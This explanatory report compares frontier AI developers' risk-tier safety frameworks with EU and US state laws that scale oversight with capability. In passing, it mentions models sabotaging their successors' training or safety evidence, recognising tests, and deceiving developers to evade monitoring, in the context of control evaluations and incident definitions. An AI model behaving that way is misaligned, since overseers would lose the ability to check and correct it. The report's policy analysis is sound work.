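# Matching public oversight of AI to capability: what frontier developers propose and what their critics answer

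## Why oversight might rise with capability

Proportionate oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that a developer's duties should grow with what its systems can do. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website would take on few new duties, while a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models would have to disclose more, submit to more tests, and perhaps wait for permission before a release. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and the companies that train them are called frontier developers or frontier labs.

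The idea has had wide support for some years. At a summit in Britain in 2023, the United States and 29 other governments signed a declaration commending a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the declaration in support of its own advice to the state's governor. In *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, Wei, Moulange and colleagues reviewed public statements by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic from around 2023 and found that all three favoured regulation scaled to risk, shared standards, and independent tests before release.

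OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, a short post of 6 November 2025, contains a later and more specific version of this idea. OpenAI wanted frontier labs to agree on safety principles and to share safety research, information about new risks and ways to ease the race between them. One example was common standards for control evaluations, which test whether a developer's restraints on a model would hold even if the model worked against them. OpenAI compared this approach to building codes and fire standards. It wanted governments to provide public oversight "commensurate with capabilities". It also raised the possibility of the whole field slowing down as it nears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of successive, more capable AI systems.

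### OpenAI's two scenarios

OpenAI said the right amount of oversight depends on which of two futures arrives. In one, AI is a "normal technology", a phrase that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor popularized in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). AI spreads as the printing press and the internet did, people have time to adapt, and ordinary policy tools work. OpenAI put the AI of late 2025 in this category. It therefore argued that most developers, open-source models and almost all uses of the technology should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens", and certainly not fifty different sets of state rules.

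In the other future, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, develops and spreads faster than anything societies have dealt with before. For this case, OpenAI proposed that developers work closely with the executive branches and safety institutes of several countries, above all on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. It did not ask for much stricter regulation, because it reasoned that if society cannot adapt in the usual way, typical regulation will probably not achieve much either. It still aimed for accountability to public institutions, but said the way to achieve it might differ from past ones.

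This leaves a large gap in the middle. OpenAI named no level of capability at which light rules should end and no body that would decide when a model had reached it. The two scenarios also differ in speed as much as in capability, and a slow approach to very capable systems fits neither of them well. (OpenAI has since moved: Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress on the company's behalf for mandatory rules.)

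OpenAI assumed that a government facing superintelligence would adopt most of the policies that suit normal technology and then add others. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, because they think some of the most important measures help in one case and do harm in the other. Restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market, which makes the risks of normal technology worse. Encouraging open models would reduce those risks but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. The conflict arises with strict oversight, but they think that some milder policies help in either case, including transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

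### The argument for proportion

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the case for scaling oversight to capability goes roughly like this:

1. The harm a model could do grows with its capabilities.
2. Oversight has costs, for developers, for regulators and for the people who would have used the products.
3. Only a few developers work at the frontier.
4. So strict duties should fall on those few, and everyone else should carry light ones.

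Recent experience supports the premise about harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the year after California passed its frontier AI law in 2025, models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These risks had previously been hypothetical. Limited understanding adds to the danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that, other things equal, people understand the most capable systems least because those systems are new.

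A bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025 shows how burdensome widely spread duties can be. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and many business users of AI wherever a system affected access to jobs, credit, insurance and the like. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, read its definitions as broad enough that an employer advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, since the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They also worry that governments have few people who understand frontier AI, and that time these people spend on harmless systems is taken away from dangerous ones. Other fields of law already concentrate attention where the risk is greater. For example, American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer supervision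 than small ones.

The premise about the number of firms is the easiest to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. OpenAI is one of them. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has released both open and closed models, and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes Grok. Outside the United States, the best-known developer is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download. Thousands of products use these few firms' models, so when one firm fixes a safety problem, many customers benefit at once. This is another reason to focus the effort on these firms.

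The step to the conclusion is a problem because the frontier moves while capability thresholds stay fixed. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier as performance no more than a year behind the best. A capability threshold is a set level of measured ability, such as real help in making a biological weapon, at which stricter duties begin. Suppose that a leading model crosses such a threshold this year and cheaper models from many developers cross it next year. If duties follow the threshold, they will apply to more and more developers, and the burden will no longer fall on only a few. If duties follow the frontier, they will stop covering last year's capability even though it is as dangerous as before.

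Ball and Ramakrishnan concede the point and say they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier, though they would still want special rules at the frontier, where new dangers appear first. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. They would use those months to build resilience through better-defended hospitals and power grids, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and rewards for people who report software flaws. Given this objection, the case for matching oversight to capability is much weaker as a way to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation than as a way to gain time and learn about new risks early.

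### What the argument takes for granted

Even at the frontier, the argument for increasing oversight with capability works only if risk rises with capability, someone can measure capability, and whoever measures it is trustworthy.

Risk depends on more than capability, most obviously on safeguards, which are measures that reduce a model's risk, such as misuse filters, monitoring, and protection of the model's files against theft. A capability test measures what a model could do for someone who got past its filters, while a safeguard test measures how hard it is to get past them. Two models with equal capability scores can pose very different risks if one has good filters and anyone can download the other. Risk also depends on how a developer runs its business. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company whose strongest model is a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous biological knowledge,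 and whose weaker model has that knowledge but little skill. Neither model looks alarming alone, but the two together might be. Oversight strictly "commensurate with capabilities" would miss such cases. Lehane writes of obligations proportionate to "capabilities and risks", which is a better formula but requires the overseer to measure both.

A developer can estimate how much computation a model will take before training it, but learns what the model can do only once it exists, and how it affects the world only after release. Lawmakers have therefore often used a compute threshold, a set number of training calculations (counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP), as a stand-in for capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepts such thresholds at most as a simple first filter, because computation predicts risk poorly and doesn't reflect how widely people use a model.

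Developers currently do most of the testing for AI capabilities. They hold the models and much of the expertise, but they also want to sell the product. A threshold can make their incentives worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that if finding a dangerous capability brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to look. An earlier AI rule in New York failed in a related way. It let companies decide whether it covered them, and many published nothing, so outsiders could not tell which were exempt and which were in breach. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in writing to Senate leaders to ask that government set the standards and that audits be compulsory and independent (ARI 2026). Under California's compromise, called "trust but verify", companies design their own risk management and disclose the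 evidence, and public bodies check it.

### Kinds of oversight, from disclosure to a halt

"More oversight" can mean many things, and people who agree that oversight should rise with capability often disagree about how strict it should become. The mildest form is disclosure, in which a developer publishes information such as its test results or its safety framework, the policy that states which capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level requires. This adds little burden, since companies already hold most of the information. In the United States, disclosure rules also face a constitutional limit, as courts are more likely to uphold a duty to publish plain facts than a duty to publish opinions.

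Incident reporting requires a developer to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. Aviation has long worked this way, with pilots reporting confidentially to NASA so that they need not fear the regulator. The developer incurs costs only when there is an incident. The government may spend much more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an estimate in the billions of dollars over ten years for handling compulsory cyber-incident reports. Under-reporting is common even where the law requires reports, and a report arrives only after the incident.

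Testing is meant to find the problem earlier. In this field, an evaluation usually means a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers run their own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, tests frontier models for the US government, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the same for the British government. Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies' tests before release have found safety problems that developers then fixed. The European Union's AI Office instead enforces the duties that the EU's AI Act places on general-purpose models.

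An audit examines the company as well as the model. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its stated rules and whether its safety claims are true, which requires access to confidential material. If an evaluation showed that a model gives a novice no useful help with a pathogen, an auditor would check whether the developer ran that test on the version it released, whether it left out a worse result, and whether anyone overruled the safety team to meet a launch date. Companies do not always distinguish audits from evaluations. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add evidence to claims about capabilities and mitigations, which is narrower than an audit of the company. Audits also vary in depth. One that has to rule out deception gives more confidence than one that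 takes the company's documents on trust, but it takes longer and costs more.

All of these can be voluntary or compulsory, and under all of them the developer still decides whether to release the model. Licensing, or any other power to block a release, gives that decision to the government. The usual comparison is with nuclear power, where each plant needs an operating licence for its site and is continuously inspected. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency that would license advanced AI. In response to such proposals, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) lists what would have to exist first, including a dedicated agency, criteria for who needs a licence, and standards for tests before release. Setting these up would take months, if not years, and licensing might favour the companies best able to afford it.

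Kapoor and Narayanan also object on grounds of liberty. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that an intervention needs a stronger justification the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A licensing law that Congress passed would do only the first two, while an emergency order that kept a model off the market could do all three. They object to the strictest measures, but they count transparency and auditing among the measures that both sides of the debate agree on.

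A halt to development goes further than a blocked release because it also stops training. A company forbidden to release a model can usually keep training it and use it internally, which is known as internal deployment. That matters a great deal if the concern is recursive self-improvement, since the AI research would happen in-house. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned a slowdown of the whole field only as a decision that safety research might one day inform. By September 2026 Lehane was asking governments for shared safety bars for deciding when development should slow or stop, without saying where those bars should be.

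## The risk tiers developers set for themselves

Some developers began to sort their models into risk tiers well before any law required it. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed late that year, and in May 2024 Google DeepMind became the third frontier company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version of that company's framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, later found twelve such policies for its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

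### How a safety framework works

Developers use different terms but follow much the same procedure. A developer first names a danger and works out how a model could contribute to it. "Biological weapons" is too broad to test, so the developer narrows it to a particular route, such as a science graduate using the model to make and release a known pathogen. It then sets the capability threshold at a point on that route, such as where the model gives the graduate significant help.

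Staff then test the model, trying to draw out everything it can do, often with its filters off. They may use automated question sets, exercises with human volunteers, and the judgement of specialists. If the model reaches the threshold, or if nobody can confidently rule that out, the framework calls for safeguards. Senior people decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release, and the company publishes its reasoning, usually in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model.

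The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, divides the middle of this process into two stages. According to its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a developer's own staff first assess the model's capabilities and then the mitigations. Outside assessors are optional at both stages.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1 in Anthropic's system cards, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain and then use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can stand in for the few hundred or so leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to new weapons at least as harmful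 as COVID-19.

Another threshold concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. It covers models that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage, making a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models working inside AI companies, because those models could interfere with their successors' training or with the evidence about their own safety.

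Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for automated research and development (R&D), which it has revised twice since February. The threshold currently applies only to AI research. Models would cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold would also be crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, with automation a plausible main cause and further acceleration likely. That doubling is measured against both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to the research.

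Doubling the pace of progress is a more demanding test than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so "effective" computation grows 9-fold. Because these gains compound, two years of progress in one would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that, because progress also depends on other things.

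For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to do alone. At CB-1, it plans to keep up its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), controls on who gets exemptions, rewards for people who find ways past the classifiers, and protection against theft. At CB-2, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use. The matching industry recommendation goes much further and would probably require security that could withstand most operations by the best state hackers. For automated R&D, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, have AI search the logs for problems, and fund ambitious security projects. It recommends that every developer also show that its own insiders, up to the chief executive,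 could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

Crossing a threshold does not automatically trigger a pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the current version, Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations, both involving models past the automated R&D threshold. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own measures fall short of theirs.

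Anthropic sets out its reasoning in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which describes a new model, a Risk Report covers all of the company's released models and some that only its staff use. Anthropic must include an internal model if it uses the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research, or if the model's risks from misalignment or automated R&D significantly exceed those in an earlier report. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly more of these risks than anything it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

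The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees who choose some of the board's members. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

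In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues on misalignment that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that known misalignment should do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and that existing controls would probably prevent catastrophe in most of the remaining cases. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models can recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. It includes Claude's review of the assessment, which can hardly count as independent because Claude is the model family being assessed.

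### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how it meets Californian and European law, and in it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must meet five criteria to become one: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Dangers that do not yet meet all five criteria, such as a model's ability to undermine safeguards, go into Research Categories, which have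 no tiers.

Each Tracked Category has two levels. High means a model could widen existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means it could open new ones. For biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help with a known threat beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

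OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model rated High to have safeguards in place before release that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so the framework required the company to halt further development until it had. On paper, this is stricter than anything Anthropic now promises to do on its own.

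Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees both. The framework covers agents used only by OpenAI's staff if those agents substantially advance the frontier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written after the change, welcomed the attention to misaligned models in internal use but objected that the framework has little force as a commitment because it hardly mentions how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

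### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. Its main tiers are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose severe risk if the company took no further measures. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation, which version 3.0 added in September 2025; and a domain that combines misalignment with machine-learning research. AI News' *DeepMind expands Frontier Safety Framework with new AI risk domains* describes the manipulation level as the power to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations.

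Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations. It also says it applies some safety measures as standard practice before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts the new levels and a heightened security standard as real improvements, but criticises the framework's thin governance section and continued reliance on the company's own judgement.

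A Google DeepMind model that reaches a critical capability level (CCL) needs a safety case, a documented argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A designated internal body must approve the safety case before any broad release, according to ConductAtlas' summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. Since September 2025, the company has also applied this review to large internal deployments of models that reach its CCLs for machine-learning research.

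| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Risk areas | Chemical and biological weapons; misalignment; automated R&D | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; manipulation; misalignment and machine-learning research |
| Levels | Four thresholds, including CB-1 and CB-2 | High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels; Tracked Capability Levels in some domains |
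| What a level triggers | Planned safeguards; tougher measures recommended for the whole industry | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A safety case before broad release |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also board and trust | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| Internal deployment | Yes, for models with significantly higher risks | Yes, for agents that substantially advance the frontier | Yes, for large deployments at the machine-learning research levels |

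### Claude Mythos 5.2 under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic released its newest top model on 9 November 2026 in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

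In biology, the open question was whether Mythos 5.2 reached CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, had placed that model at CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, below CB-2. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had people work with the model on two demanding scientific tasks, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5.

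The weaknesses were in judgement. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable at literature review and computational analysis but did not place it at CB-2. Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, agreed with the decision but reasonably asked how high the numbers would have had to be for Anthropic to decide otherwise.

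The decision about automated R&D was much closer. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before release and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. That finding rested mainly on a task about speeding up the training of a small language model and on information from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was not certain. This bears on whether the model could replace Anthropic's researchers, but a doubling of the pace of progress can also trigger the policy. In the system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

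The next day, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this statement and the card's can both be true, though they sound like opposites, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

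Others think Anthropic was late. Days earlier, Cotra (2026) had used a METR investigation inside Anthropic to argue, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that the company had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz objects to the card's verdict, citing the investigation's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

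The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. An estimate of how much AI speeds up research compares the present with a world without AI help. Since July, Anthropic has not counted that comparison alone as enough to cross its threshold. If AI doubled the speed of research while other sources of progress declined, so that the overall pace stayed the same, the threshold would not be crossed. This is defensible for a rule meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could account for half of all progress without any change of tier.

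Anthropic had raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low" by the time of Mythos 5.1, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less sure of its models' behaviour. It kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2.

The safeguards follow a pattern that began in June with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). When someone asked Fable 5 about certain dangerous topics, a less capable model answered instead, which happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Fable 5.1 stayed at CB-1 and kept the same biological safeguards. Because its cyber capabilities had grown, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the cyber safeguards and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. Fable 5.2 keeps the division between a guarded model for everyone and a less guarded one for vetted users.

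### Where the tiers do not match

Those cyber safeguards are not tied to a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has none for cybersecurity. In June Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world and restricted access to it for that reason. OpenAI does have cyber tiers, and on 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. If Anthropic had built Astra, the same test results would have led to cyber safeguards but would not have placed the model in a tier that applies during development.

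The thresholds differ even where two companies track the same danger. A model that, connected to laboratory equipment, could make a known and regulated pathogen from start to finish without human help would be Critical at OpenAI. At Anthropic it would reach CB-1 but not necessarily CB-2, because CB-2 is about new weapons and the scarce expertise behind them.

Developers' risk thresholds vary most for AI research. OpenAI's High level begins when a model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would, compared with 2024. Its Critical level begins when a model is equivalent to a superhuman research scientist, or when, for several months, a generational improvement in models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind set one level at AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and another at the full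 automation of any Google team that works on improving AI. If AI doubled a company's rate of progress, the company might therefore be at Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's level for acceleration, but well short of the fivefold speed-up that OpenAI treats as Critical.

Only Google DeepMind has a tier for manipulation. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in 2025. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it. If a regulator imposed strict duties at each company's top tier, those duties would therefore start at different capabilities from company to company, and for some dangers they would never start.

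### What the Frontier Model Forum has aligned

The companies know about this problem and have used the Frontier Model Forum to work on it. Since April 2025 the Forum has published technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice, and has invited researchers and companies to help harmonise them. The first report, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), gives developers a common name for tests of whether a model could increase risks to public safety, mainly through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or advanced autonomous behaviour.

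That report describes emerging practice across the field rather than prescribing a single method. It allows for differences in testing, because tests vary in cost and in how strong their evidence is, and because companies differ in their resources and in how they expect people to use their models. This is reasonable while the science is young. A shared vocabulary makes it easier to compare two system cards, but readers still can't tell from it whether the two companies would have put the same model in the same tier.

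The Frontier Model Forum went further on cyber risk. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) draws on discussions among experts from member companies and reports an emerging consensus on the core thresholds, how to test for them and what to do when a model reaches them. The Forum also asks companies to weigh the benefits to defenders, because the ability to find software flaws helps attackers exploit them and defenders repair them. Anthropic, a founding member, has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy five times since the start of February, and the policy still has no cyber threshold.

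## Laws that scale duties with size and capability

Developers can change their safety frameworks at any time, but four laws now set legal duties for the largest models or the companies that train them. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All four first apply a compute threshold, but only the European Union can also include a model below it based on the model's capabilities.

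### The European Union

The AI Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* gives the legal definition, under which a risk is systemic if it is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

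A model belongs in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, regardless of the provider's revenue. The Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. It can change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

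A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition or after it learns that the model will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice can be due before the model exists. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the provider argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the tier.

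Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The Act describes these extra duties only briefly. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote and the Commission's AI Office published on 10 July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*.

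The duties apply whether or not a provider signs the voluntary Code. Under the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

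The Code's safety chapter resembles the companies' own frameworks but adds oversight by a regulator. Signatories must assess and reduce risks before each major release, a process that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged to go far beyond industry practice at the time. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that they must also give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market. They must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also lists a 15-day limit for reporting serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

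These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. The maximum fine under the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office intends to keep starting with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers only where the dialogues fail.

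### California

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) reports. The law sets thresholds for training compute and revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a frontier model, defined as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This compute threshold is ten times the European figure. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

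The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires fairly little of the smaller companies. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and leave whistleblowers free to speak. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new model, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

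"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading its developer's or user's control. The list omits mass manipulation, for which Google DeepMind has a tier.

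SB 53 sets no capability thresholds. Each large developer chooses its own, and its framework must describe how it defines and assesses them. These choices are enforceable, because a developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises more therefore takes on more legal risk, which gives developers an incentive to promise less. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

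SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts as an incident only if it results in death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. If a foreign government stole a frontier model, the developer would have no duty under the law to tell the state until such harm occurred. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

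Only the state's attorney general can seek the fines, and only from large developers, even though smaller ones must report incidents too. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the thresholds every year and recommend changes, but unlike the European Commission, it can't make them itself.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, the same definition of catastrophic risk and almost the same framework. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report most incidents, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred, so they can't gain time by delaying a formal finding.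 Repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million each.

New York also sets up an office inside its Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so the duties could grow without a new statute. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to add duties.

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Illinois uses the same thresholds as the other two states and the same deadlines and maximum fines as New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mainly adds a yearly outside audit. The duties to undergo this audit and to publish a framework start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the act.

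| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue needed for full duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Can an authority add a model below the threshold? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Incident deadlines | 2, 5 or 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
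| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who enforces it | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general; office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general; Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
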